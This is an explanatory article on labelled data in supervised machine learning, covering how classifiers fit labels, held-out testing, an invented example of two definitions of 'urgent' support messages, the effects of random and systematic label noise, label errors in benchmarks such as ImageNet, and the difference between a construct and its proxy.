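# Labelled data and the meaning of a label in supervised machine learning

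## What is a labelled example, and what does a classifier learn from it?

In supervised machine learning, a program derives a rule for answering a question from examples that already have answers. The answer attached to an example is its label. When the possible answers form a short fixed list, such as "damaging" and "not damaging" for an edit to an encyclopedia article, the task is classification and the rule is a classifier. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are many of the programs that look for tumours in medical scans. A classifier can learn only the distinction recorded in its labels, so its usefulness depends heavily on who decided what each label meant and whether the people who later use the classifier understand the labels the same way.

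### Fitting a rule to labelled pairs

A labelled example is an input paired with its label. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces the idea with a school exam. For each of last year's students, a teacher knows the average homework grade, out of 100, and whether the student passed the final. Each student is one example, with the grade as input and "passed" or "failed" as label. A decision stump, about the simplest classifier for this task, predicts a pass above a threshold grade and a failure below it. To find the threshold, a program can try a set of candidates, count how many of last year's students each one gets wrong, and keep the one with the fewest errors.

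In symbols, the program looks for

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $n$ is the number of examples. $h$ is a candidate rule, and $h(x_i)$ is its answer for input $x_i$. The loss, $\ell$, is the penalty for giving that answer when the label is $y_i$. The usual choice in classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the answer and the label differ and 0 if they match. The average loss is the sum of the penalties divided by $n$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate rules, and "arg min" selects the one with the lowest average loss. A large neural network has too many candidates to try them all, so the training program changes the network's numerical parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the average loss. The textbook *Patterns, predictions,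 and actions* (2021) uses the standard name for this procedure, empirical risk minimization. The "risk" is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, and the average loss on the available examples is used as an estimate of it.

The choice of loss can reflect a judgement about the consequences of mistakes. Seldin's example is a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire means losing the house and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. A different house would call for a different loss. But the loss determines only how much a mistake counts. Whether a prediction is a mistake at all depends on $y_i$, and nothing else in the formula reflects what the requester cares about. The nearest-neighbour classifier, an old method, shows this dependence clearly. It keeps the training examples, finds the few that most resemble a new input, and returns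 the label that most of them carry, so it can only return labels that were already in the training data.

### The held-out test

A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier that consults a single neighbour will normally make no errors on its own training set, because the closest stored example to each input is that input itself. Model builders therefore set some labelled examples aside as a test set, train on the rest, and report the error on the test set. If they also want to choose among several classifiers, they need a third portion, the validation set, to make the choice, because the chosen classifier tends to do better on the data used to choose it than on other data.

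The habit of separating training data from test data took hold in the late 1980s, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*. Two things helped it spread: a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, and TIMIT, a collection of American speech recordings already divided into training and test portions. The split has since become the field's way of comparing models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the working rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

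The test examples need labels too, and these normally come from the same people following the same instructions. The classifier learns to imitate the training labels, and its accuracy is then measured against the test labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reliability of labelled data therefore limits both what a model can learn and how anyone can evaluate it. Scattered mistakes by labellers, known as label noise, tend to appear in the score as disagreements, but a wrong definition applied consistently to both the training and test examples does not. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) observes that analysts usually assume, without saying so, that their reference labels are perfect, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

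Published accuracy figures measure agreement with labels. For one version of the English Wikipedia damage classifier, the statistics cover 19,445 edits, of which 743 carried the label "damaging", and the classifier picked out 412 of those. Changing the labels can change the accuracy. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a team that trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser types, trained again, and got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. Planners choosing a landing site for a rover might need only 5 types, or they might need a distinction that the merger removed.

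### Ten messages and two meanings of "urgent"

Suppose a company supplies equipment to shops and clinics, and its support manager asks an engineer for a classifier to pick out urgent messages. "Urgent" could mean that the customer says the matter is urgent (the say-so definition) or that delay would cause harm (the harm definition). Here are ten invented messages, labelled under each definition.

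| | Message | Customer says it is urgent | Delay would cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | URGENT: please change the logo on our invoices. | urgent | not urgent |
| 2 | The card reader has stopped and customers are walking out. | not urgent | urgent |
| 3 | How do I print last year's invoices? | not urgent | not urgent |
| 4 | Urgent! All our tills are down and we are losing sales. | urgent | urgent |
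| 5 | Can someone send me the new brochure ASAP? | urgent | not urgent |
| 6 | The vaccine fridge at our clinic failed an hour ago. | not urgent | urgent |
| 7 | Urgent request: please add me to the newsletter. | urgent | not urgent |
| 8 | The heater has stopped and our residents are elderly. | not urgent | urgent |
| 9 | There is a smell of burning from the new heater. | not urgent | urgent |
| 10 | Urgent: the freezer failed and the stock is thawing. | urgent | urgent |

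The engineer trains on messages 1 to 6 and keeps 7 to 10 for the test. The learning algorithm has only three candidate rules. The first classifies a message as urgent if the text contains a pressure word ("urgent" or "ASAP"), the second if it contains a fault word ("stopped", "down" or "failed"), and the third if it contains a question mark. The algorithm counts each rule's errors on the six training messages and keeps the rule with the fewest.

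With the say-so labels, the pressure-word rule makes no errors, the question-mark rule makes three and the fault-word rule makes four. With the harm labels, the fault-word rule makes no errors, the pressure-word rule makes four and the question-mark rule makes five. The same algorithm, run on the same six messages, therefore returns the pressure-word rule for the say-so labels and the fault-word rule for the harm labels. These two classifiers give different outputs on six of the ten messages.

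The pressure-word rule agrees with the say-so labels on all four held-out messages. The fault-word rule agrees with the harm labels on three of the four. It misses message 9, which reports a smell of burning, because that message contains no fault word. Suppose the manager wanted to prevent harm but the engineer used the say-so labels. The engineer would report a perfect score, although the same classifier agrees with the harm labels on only one message in four. It puts the newsletter request at the top of the queue and leaves the cold residents waiting. Anyone who compared the two classifiers by their own test scores, 100% and 75%, would pick the one the manager did not want. Four messages are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a larger test set labelled in the same way would not fix this problem.

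A test finds an error only where the prediction differs from the label. It can therefore reveal the error on the burning smell, but with say-so labels it misses the one on the newsletter request, because there the prediction and the label agree.

A misunderstanding can arise even when nobody is careless. The manager is the requester, the person who asks for a classifier and has a use for it. The engineer is the model builder, who turns the request into data, labels and a trained model. The labellers read messages and mark them. The manager might say "urgent" with harm in mind. The engineer, wanting an instruction that people can apply quickly, writes "mark the message if the customer says it is urgent", and the labellers follow it exactly. In a small project one person may play all of these parts, which makes a misunderstanding less likely but still possible, since people also change their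 minds about what they meant.

Real labellers behave like this. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four sets of rules, each prohibiting three features, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. For each set, they took 2,000 images or texts and collected twenty judgements per item by each of two methods. Some participants never saw the rule and only noted whether each feature was present (is this dog large?), and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Other participants saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although in principle the two methods should give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.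 Classifiers trained on the feature labels also classified items as violations more often than human judges did.

The researchers also tested whether the labels differed only because participants who saw the rule knew more about the situation. In a further condition, people learned the setting (that the clothes were for an office or school, say) but still answered only the feature questions. Their labels still differed on average from those of the people who judged violations. The effect was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments, so changing the question can matter a great deal or hardly at all, and it would be hard to guess which beforehand.

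### Where labels come from

Even when a label comes from a sensor, somebody has to decide what the sensor's output counts as. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a catalogue of "fresh" impact craters on Mars, in which a crater qualified only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. A crater that formed last year in a place with no earlier image would not count as fresh, whatever it looked like.

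Experts supply labels when labelling requires specialist training. For one set of brain scans, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto image slices by hand. Expert labels also remain in use after the circumstances in which experts gave them have changed. A widely used mushroom dataset, for example, takes its labels from a field guide and has two classes, "edible" and "poisonous". Its compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is sensible for foragers, but the dataset does not record which ones they were. A classifier trained on it therefore learns to label mushrooms "poisonous" if they are either poisonous or of unknown edibility.

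Crowds of paid workers make very large collections possible. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. The categories came from the nouns in WordNet, an existing lexical database, and were not chosen by the workers. According to *Datasets*, each worker saw a candidate image and decided whether it belonged to the category for which a search engine had returned it.

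The easiest labels to obtain are often found traces, which are records people left while doing something else. In *ORES*, a study of the Wikipedia classifier service of that name, Halfaker and Geiger (2020) trained classifiers of article quality on ratings that editors had already given to articles. Where no usable trace existed, they had to ask volunteers to label items from scratch, and some classifiers needed tens of thousands of labelled items.

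In synthetic data, the label comes before the example. Researchers who insert artificial nodules into real lung scans know where each nodule is, though the images can only be as realistic as the researchers' idea of a nodule. Increasingly, models do the labelling, but the labels still depend on how the category is defined. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes texts on which three language models all reversed their label when one clause of the definition changed. One such text, about an assassination, counted under the Global Terrorism Database's definition but not under a version that requires the target to have been killed.

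### "Ground truth"

Labels that model builders treat as correct are called "ground truth", whatever their source. The phrase suggests something firmer than a compiler's decision about mushrooms, and its history explains why. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces it to an 1833 poem, where it meant a fundamental truth, and then to military reconnaissance. American intelligence papers of 1964 use it for the actual conditions beneath an aircraft's sensors, including the weather and the materials exposed at the target. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020) also places the term's background in aerial reconnaissance. By 1965 the term had reached the civilian literature on remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. If an aerial photograph seemed to show wheat, someone could go to the field to check.

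The term "ground truth" had critics even in remote sensing. In a 1972 report for NASA, Roger Hoffer noted that collection errors had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and preferred "surface observations". The phrase spread anyway, and Woodhouse counted some 6,000 remote-sensing articles that used it and more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering. As it spread, it acquired another sense, which the Oxford English Dictionary now records: a set of data "considered to be accurate and reliable" and used to calibrate a model or an algorithm. In this sense, the phrase describes how people regard a set of records rather than the state of a place. Woodhouse wants remote sensing to drop the phrase, and treats it as a colloquialism for what measurement theory calls "the accepted reference value". That term is useful because it prompts readers to ask who accepted the value.

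The manager, the engineer and the labellers have to agree among themselves what "urgent" covers, because they can't settle it by visiting a field. They can then check whether the labels follow that agreement. Halfaker and Geiger, who did this work with Wikipedia's volunteer editors, call labelled data "the heart of any model" and say that they concentrate on labelled observations to help requesters "understand and negotiate the *meaning to be modeled*".

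## How much harm do wrong labels do?

Suppose the support manager and the engineer have agreed that "urgent" means delay would cause harm, and the labellers understand the rule. The labellers will still mislabel some messages because they read quickly, get tired and occasionally click the wrong button. The damage depends at least as much on the pattern of the mistakes as on their number. Neural networks have learned well from training sets in which most labels were wrong. But a much smaller number of mistakes, all in the same direction, can bias a classifier however much data it has, and can make a poor classifier score better than a perfect one.

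### Random, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

Label noise is random if every label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the message's content or true label. A labeller who accidentally clicks the wrong label on one message in fifty produces this kind of noise.

Label noise is class-dependent if the chance of an error depends on the true label. Labellers who mark a message "urgent" only when they see an obvious reason will miss more urgent messages than they wrongly mark as urgent. When there are many classes, some wrong labels are also more likely than others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the example of a tiger, which is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

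Noise is input-dependent if the chance of an error also varies among examples with the same true label. For instance, labellers may mislabel urgent messages from polite customers more often than urgent messages from angry ones.

### How flipped labels move the cut-off

Many classifiers work by estimating a probability and comparing it with a cut-off, usually 1/2. Let $p(x)$ be the true share of urgent messages among messages with the features $x$. Suppose the noise is class-dependent: labellers miss a share $r_1$ of the urgent messages and wrongly mark a share $r_0$ of the others as urgent. An "urgent" label can then arise in two ways. Either the message is urgent and the labeller notices, which has probability $(1-r_1)p(x)$, or it is not urgent and the labeller marks it anyway, which has probability $r_0(1-p(x))$. The observed rate of "urgent" labels is the sum:

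$$q(x) = (1-r_1)\,p(x) + r_0\,(1-p(x)) = (1-r_1-r_0)\,p(x) + r_0$$

A classifier with enough examples learns $q(x)$, because the labels are all it has. It marks a message as urgent if $q(x)$ exceeds 1/2. As long as $r_1 + r_0$ is below 1, that is the same as requiring

$$p(x) > \frac{1/2 - r_0}{1 - r_1 - r_0}$$

If labellers flip 20% of the labels in both directions, the true cut-off is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The classifier's probabilities are off (a message that is certainly urgent gets 0.8), but it makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. If the labellers instead miss 30% of urgent messages and never mark a non-urgent message as urgent, the true cut-off rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A type of message that is urgent 65% of the time then has an observed rate of 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.46, so the classifier classifies it as not urgent even though most such messages are urgent.

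An engineer who knows the two error rates can repair this damage by moving the cut-off to the value of $q$ at which $p$ equals 1/2, which is 0.35 in the example. This works because $q(x)$ still rises with $p(x)$, so the classifier puts messages in the right order. Estimating the rates requires a sample of messages with trustworthy labels. If $r_1 + r_0$ equals 1, no repair is possible, because every message has the same observed rate and the labels contain no information about urgency.

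Input-dependent noise is harder to repair. Suppose half of the urgent messages are polite, and the labellers miss 60% of those and none of the rest, so they still miss 30% overall, as before. The observed rate for polite messages is now $0.4\,p(x)$, which can never reach 1/2, so the classifier will not mark any polite message as urgent, even one from a clinic whose vaccine fridge has certainly failed. The correct cut-off for blunt messages is still 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 for all messages, which was the exact remedy in the previous case, would let blunt messages through at a true probability of 0.35 while still requiring 0.875 for polite ones. An engineer who knew only that labellers missed 30% of urgent messages could not tell whether to lower the cut-off for all messages or only for polite ones.

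### Training on mostly wrong labels

The derivation assumes there are enough examples, and label noise increases how many are needed. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, the measured difference between two types of message shrinks to 0.6 of its true size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller difference as reliably takes about 1/0.36, or 2.8, times as many examples.

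Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, studied training sets in which most labels were wrong. They added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones, trained networks on the mixture and tested them on clean labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still got 91% right with 100 random labels for every clean one. In that training set, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 expected if all were random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network still reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five per clean one, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 70% of images.

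The researchers also tried noise that favoured particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. This is the many-class version of the condition in the derivation. Given enough data, a network that picks the most frequent label for each type of input will be right as long as the correct label is the most frequent.

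The network needed more clean labels as the proportion of noisy ones rose. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In all of these experiments, the wrong label could depend on the image's class but not on the image itself. The paper is therefore good evidence about careless labelling, but little evidence about labellers who consistently misread one sort of example.

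A year earlier, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) had reported a seemingly opposite result. The researchers replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, which left no relation between images and labels to learn. Standard networks still reached 100% or nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, but only about 10% on the test set, which is chance. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network still fitted the whole training set, but its test accuracy fell steadily as the random share rose.

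The two papers' findings are compatible because their experiments introduced wrong labels differently. Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, so more noise meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct examples and added wrong ones, and they argue that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining wrong ones. Because a model can memorise wrong labels, a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence that they are correct.

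*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) later repeated the random-label experiment with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on altered copies of each image. The networks still learned useful visual features, and fitted the random labels only in their last layers. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that memorised the same random labels make the same predictions on the training images but substantially different predictions on new ones.

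### Testing against wrong labels

Noise in the test labels distorts the score even when the classifier itself is fine. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the classifier's own. A perfect classifier scores 95%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A classifier that is right 95% of the time matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), so it scores 90.5%. In general, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ gets the score

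$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

where $e$ is the share of wrong labels. Higher accuracy still means a higher score, provided $e$ is below 1/2. Anyone who knows $e$ can also work backwards from the score to the accuracy. In this respect independent errors are fairly harmless. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of language models' safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, checked this by simulation, flipping its labels at random 1,000 times at realistic error rates and above. The rankings of the models barely moved, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper adds that this does not rule out systematic bias.

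Systematic bias in the labels can reverse the ranking of classifiers. Suppose a third classifier has learned the labellers' mistakes from the training set, so that it gives the same wrong answers as they do on 5% of the test examples and is right on the rest. Its true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 100%, five points above the perfect classifier.

### Errors in well-known test sets

Real benchmarks contain both sorts of error. Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular image, text and sound datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model's predictions to flag labels that looked unlikely, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. For the two largest datasets, they showed the workers only a sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with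 it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

The researchers then compared 34 published networks on ImageNet. Removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged, but it nearly reversed on the images with corrected labels. The large network NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small network ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal follows from the scoring, since a prediction cannot match both a wrong label and its correction. But the larger networks did reproduce more of the wrong labels, on images they had not trained on.

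The researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images to see how common errors had to be before this mattered for the whole test set. Once correctable errors rose from 2.9% of the set to about 9%, ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company's own data could easily be that noisy, and an engineer who saw only the original labels would still pick ResNet-50.

A network can learn a labelling mistake, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows. ImageNet gives each image one label, although many images show several of its 1,000 categories. Five raters judged up to eight candidate labels for an image side by side, and the researchers kept every label that the combined ratings supported. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels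 would have matched the original label about 30% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. Evidently they had learned which object the original labelling procedure tended to favour. Progress on the benchmark partly reflected this. Across the weaker half of the models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 points across the stronger half.

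Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), a team in Prague, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven labellers, revised the class definitions as problems came up, and had the labellers draw a box around each object that stands out at first sight. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. On images with at least one valid label, the accuracy of the language model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% under the new labels, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%. Some of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts. But both models were scored this way and GPT-5.4 gained far more, so the old labels had evidently put it at a disadvantage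 because it had not trained on them.

Estimates of ImageNet's error rate vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Share of ImageNet validation labels judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues: flagged by a model, confirmed by crowd workers | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues: with an expert check of unflagged images added | about 20% |
| Beyer and colleagues' labels | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues' labels | about 12% |

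The 15.7% comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which also reports that the two full relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Corrected labels can also be wrong, and they depend on the rules used to make them.

Selecting for difficult examples also concentrates labelling errors. When models do too well on a test, benchmark builders often keep only the examples that the models get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet images and found 1,892 that all of them missed. Of those with a clear verdict on the label, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built with such a filter, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting these labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved the top ten models by at most two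 places. Human selection can prevent this build-up of errors. For ImageNet-A, whose builders had people pick out clear images after the filter, the estimated error rate was 10%, no worse than in ImageNet itself.

Recent audits of other current datasets have found similar problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of right and wrong answers from 114 models to flag suspicious items in seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotated images from COCO and KITTI, two standard tests of finding objects in pictures, and counted 40% more objects than the original labels in COCO and 60% more in KITTI. Some of the increase comes from regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. But when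 an object is simply missing from the labels, a detector that finds it is scored as having raised a false alarm. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that annotation errors distort scores and rankings in text-to-SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries.

HH-RLHF is a collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers, which developers use to train and test models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the evaluation portion of HH-RLHF using three language models as arbiters. One arbiter confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The arbiters differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong, so the true number of errors depends on the standard chosen.

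### Splitting a labeller's error into parts

"Wrong label" covers several different events. Chew and colleagues borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate them. If labeller $i$ labels example $j$ on occasion $t$, the answer depends on

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, and $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the example, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous sentence, and affects everyone who sees it. The labeller's own stable tendency, due for instance to lack of expertise or a habit of leniency, is $\rho_i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip. For categorical labels, the sum on the right is a propensity to give the correct answer, which a standard curve converts into a probability. The researchers then allow for a fourth component, $\delta_{ij}$, for a labeller consistently reading an example in a different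 but defensible way, which is disagreement but not necessarily error.

They tested the model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four labellers each labelled the same 500 sentence pairs and explained their answers in writing. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. This second round is unusual, and it makes it possible to separate labels given by mistake from labels the labeller believed were right.

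The researchers first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. The odds of an error varied most between sentence pairs (standard deviation of 0.74 on the logarithmic scale), less between labellers (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error, but that figure needs some caution because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the labelling patterns.

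They then counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it. The variation between sentence pairs fell almost to zero (0.05), and the variation between labellers rose to 1.19. People were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs (an odds ratio of 0.68). Labels that looked confused to others often reflected the labeller's settled reading. Some labellers also accepted certain colleagues' answers more readily than others', even after the analysis allowed for how strict each judge was.

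Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain the labels in this task better than random scatter around one truth. With four labellers and one task, the study is more a demonstration than a general finding, and they acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut. Still, the components can help decide what to spend money on. Clearer examples and instructions reduce $\beta_j$, training reduces $\rho_i$, and rest breaks or a second look reduce $\sigma_{ijt}$.

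### "More data will fix it"

A large enough dataset largely makes up for random labelling errors, and the experiments with 100 random labels per clean one are strong evidence of this. It does not make up for systematic errors. If labellers miss 30% of urgent messages, the cut-off is 0.71 whether the dataset has a thousand messages or a billion, and the extra data only makes the classifier settle more exactly on that wrong value.

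Collecting more labels for each example has the same limit. If each labeller has an 80% chance of getting a message right, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and a vote of five 94.2%. If each has only a 40% chance on a harder message, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote of five 31.7%. Every additional pair of labellers then makes the final label less likely to be right, though it looks more trustworthy because more people voted on it.

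Even these figures assume that labellers err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli asked nine leading language models to judge natural language inference examples and found that their votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. People who learned from the same faulty instructions would also make correlated errors. Volkov and colleagues focused on training labellers and repeatedly revising the definitions, because majority voting reduces random errors but not systematic ones. They admit that if the shared table defines a class wrongly, the error spreads to every image containing that class.

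### More examples, or more labels for each?

A project with money for 3,000 labels can label 3,000 messages once or 1,000 messages three times. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that labelling more examples once each is the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers. A rough calculation shows why. If labellers are right 80% of the time, wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers to 0.6 of its true size. Taking the majority of three labels per message raises this to 0.79. But a test set with three times as many messages measures the gap about 1.73 times as precisely, and 1.73 × 0.6 is 1.04, which is more than 0.79. This assumes that unlabelled messages cost nothing and that errors are independent, and it applies only to choosing between classifiers. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 77% against these single labels, which would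 be a very misleading measure of its quality.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same advice by experiment, finding that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the same trade-off with a simulator based on datasets about toxic language, chatbot safety and offensiveness. According to The Decoder's summary, it found that the usual one to five raters per example are often too few. The number needed rises further if the analysis accounts for each rater's consistency across items. In *Improving Reproducibility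 in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing this raised the best number of raters per item for one safety dataset from 40 to 100.

Most of this conflict arises because the labels serve different purposes. Dorner and Hardt assume that each example has one correct answer and that a label is a noisy report of it. The studies that favour many raters try to measure how a population would respond, and one answer reveals little about a population that is split 60 to 40. But this difference in purpose does not explain every result. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) aimed to predict how panels of labellers would vote, mostly on the emotion in recorded dialogue, and still found that spreading the labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested.

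Choosing labels for training is a slightly different decision, between many cheap labels and a few good ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned language models on five yes-or-no tasks, with good labels priced at $1 each and weak ones at 10 cents. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. From $256 to about $1,000 a mixture did best, and above that only good labels were worth buying. The thresholds are specific to those tasks and prices, but the order makes sense because a small budget cannot buy enough good labels to train on, and once the budget is large enough to do so, weak labels mostly add errors.

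Not every example needs the same number of labels. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) combines the labellers' answers with a trained classifier's prediction, weights each by its estimated reliability, and computes how likely each final label is to be correct. The engineer can then pay for another label only where that probability is low. This method catches slips well, but it is much less likely to catch the overlooked polite messages, because a classifier trained on those labels will also classify them as not urgent.

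## What is a label supposed to measure?

Labels can be correct and still be of no use to the person who asked for them. Suppose the engineer, to avoid paying labellers, uses the company's records and labels a message urgent if staff answered it within an hour. The records are accurate to the second, but these labels measure how staff behaved, and the manager wanted to know what harm a delay would do. Some messages would be labelled urgent only because they were easy to answer, and the message about the vaccine fridge would be labelled not urgent because it arrived at ten at night and nobody answered it until morning.

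### Constructs, operationalisations and proxies

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapt vocabulary from the social sciences for people who build software. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or the urgency of a message. An operationalisation is the rule or procedure that turns the construct into recorded values. It always rests on assumptions, which Jacobs and Wallach want model builders to write down and test before anyone relies on the results.

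Even height, which seems to need no assumptions, needs a few. Somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be the more relevant figure. Once that is settled, the person has a true height $h$, and each reading differs from it by some error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$-th reading and $\epsilon_n$ is its error. If the errors average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches $h$. The errors in heights listed on dating websites don't average to zero. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so a researcher who averaged the profiles would overestimate both averages and the difference between them.

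Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly, and the simplest way to record it is to use income instead. Income is then a proxy, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for a construct. A researcher can treat recorded income as status ($s = \hat{i}$) only if two assumptions hold, that status equals income ($s = i$) and that recorded income equals actual income ($\hat{i} = i$). The first assumption fails for a wealthy artist with a low income. The second failed in the British benefits system Universal Credit, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach cite. The system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits.

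A proxy often takes over the name of the construct. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of past salary as a measure of employee quality, which turns existing pay gaps by gender and race into gaps in "quality". Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, find the same habit in research on text. Language models can represent a document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers have used the distance between two embeddings as a measure of "novelty" or "creativity" with little evidence that it is one. Suppose the numbers neatly separated a document's ideas, $\mathbf{c}$, from its topic and style, $\mathbf{z}$. The squared distance between documents 1 and 2 would still be

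$$\lVert \mathbf{e}_1 - \mathbf{e}_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{c}_1 - \mathbf{c}_2 \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{z}_1 - \mathbf{z}_2 \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the whole embedding. An old idea in unfamiliar vocabulary could score as high as a new idea in the usual vocabulary.

### Bad application and bad definition

For labels on a numerical scale, a little algebra separates two failures:

$$\hat{y} - c = (\hat{y} - y) + (y - c)$$

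Here $c$ is the value of the construct, $y$ is the value that the operationalisation gives when applied perfectly, and $\hat{y}$ is the value in the records. The first bracket is the error from applying the definition badly, and the second is the error in the definition itself. Training the labellers or asking several of them about each example can reduce the first error but not the second. With the engineer's reply-time labels, the first error is practically zero, so almost all the error comes from the definition.

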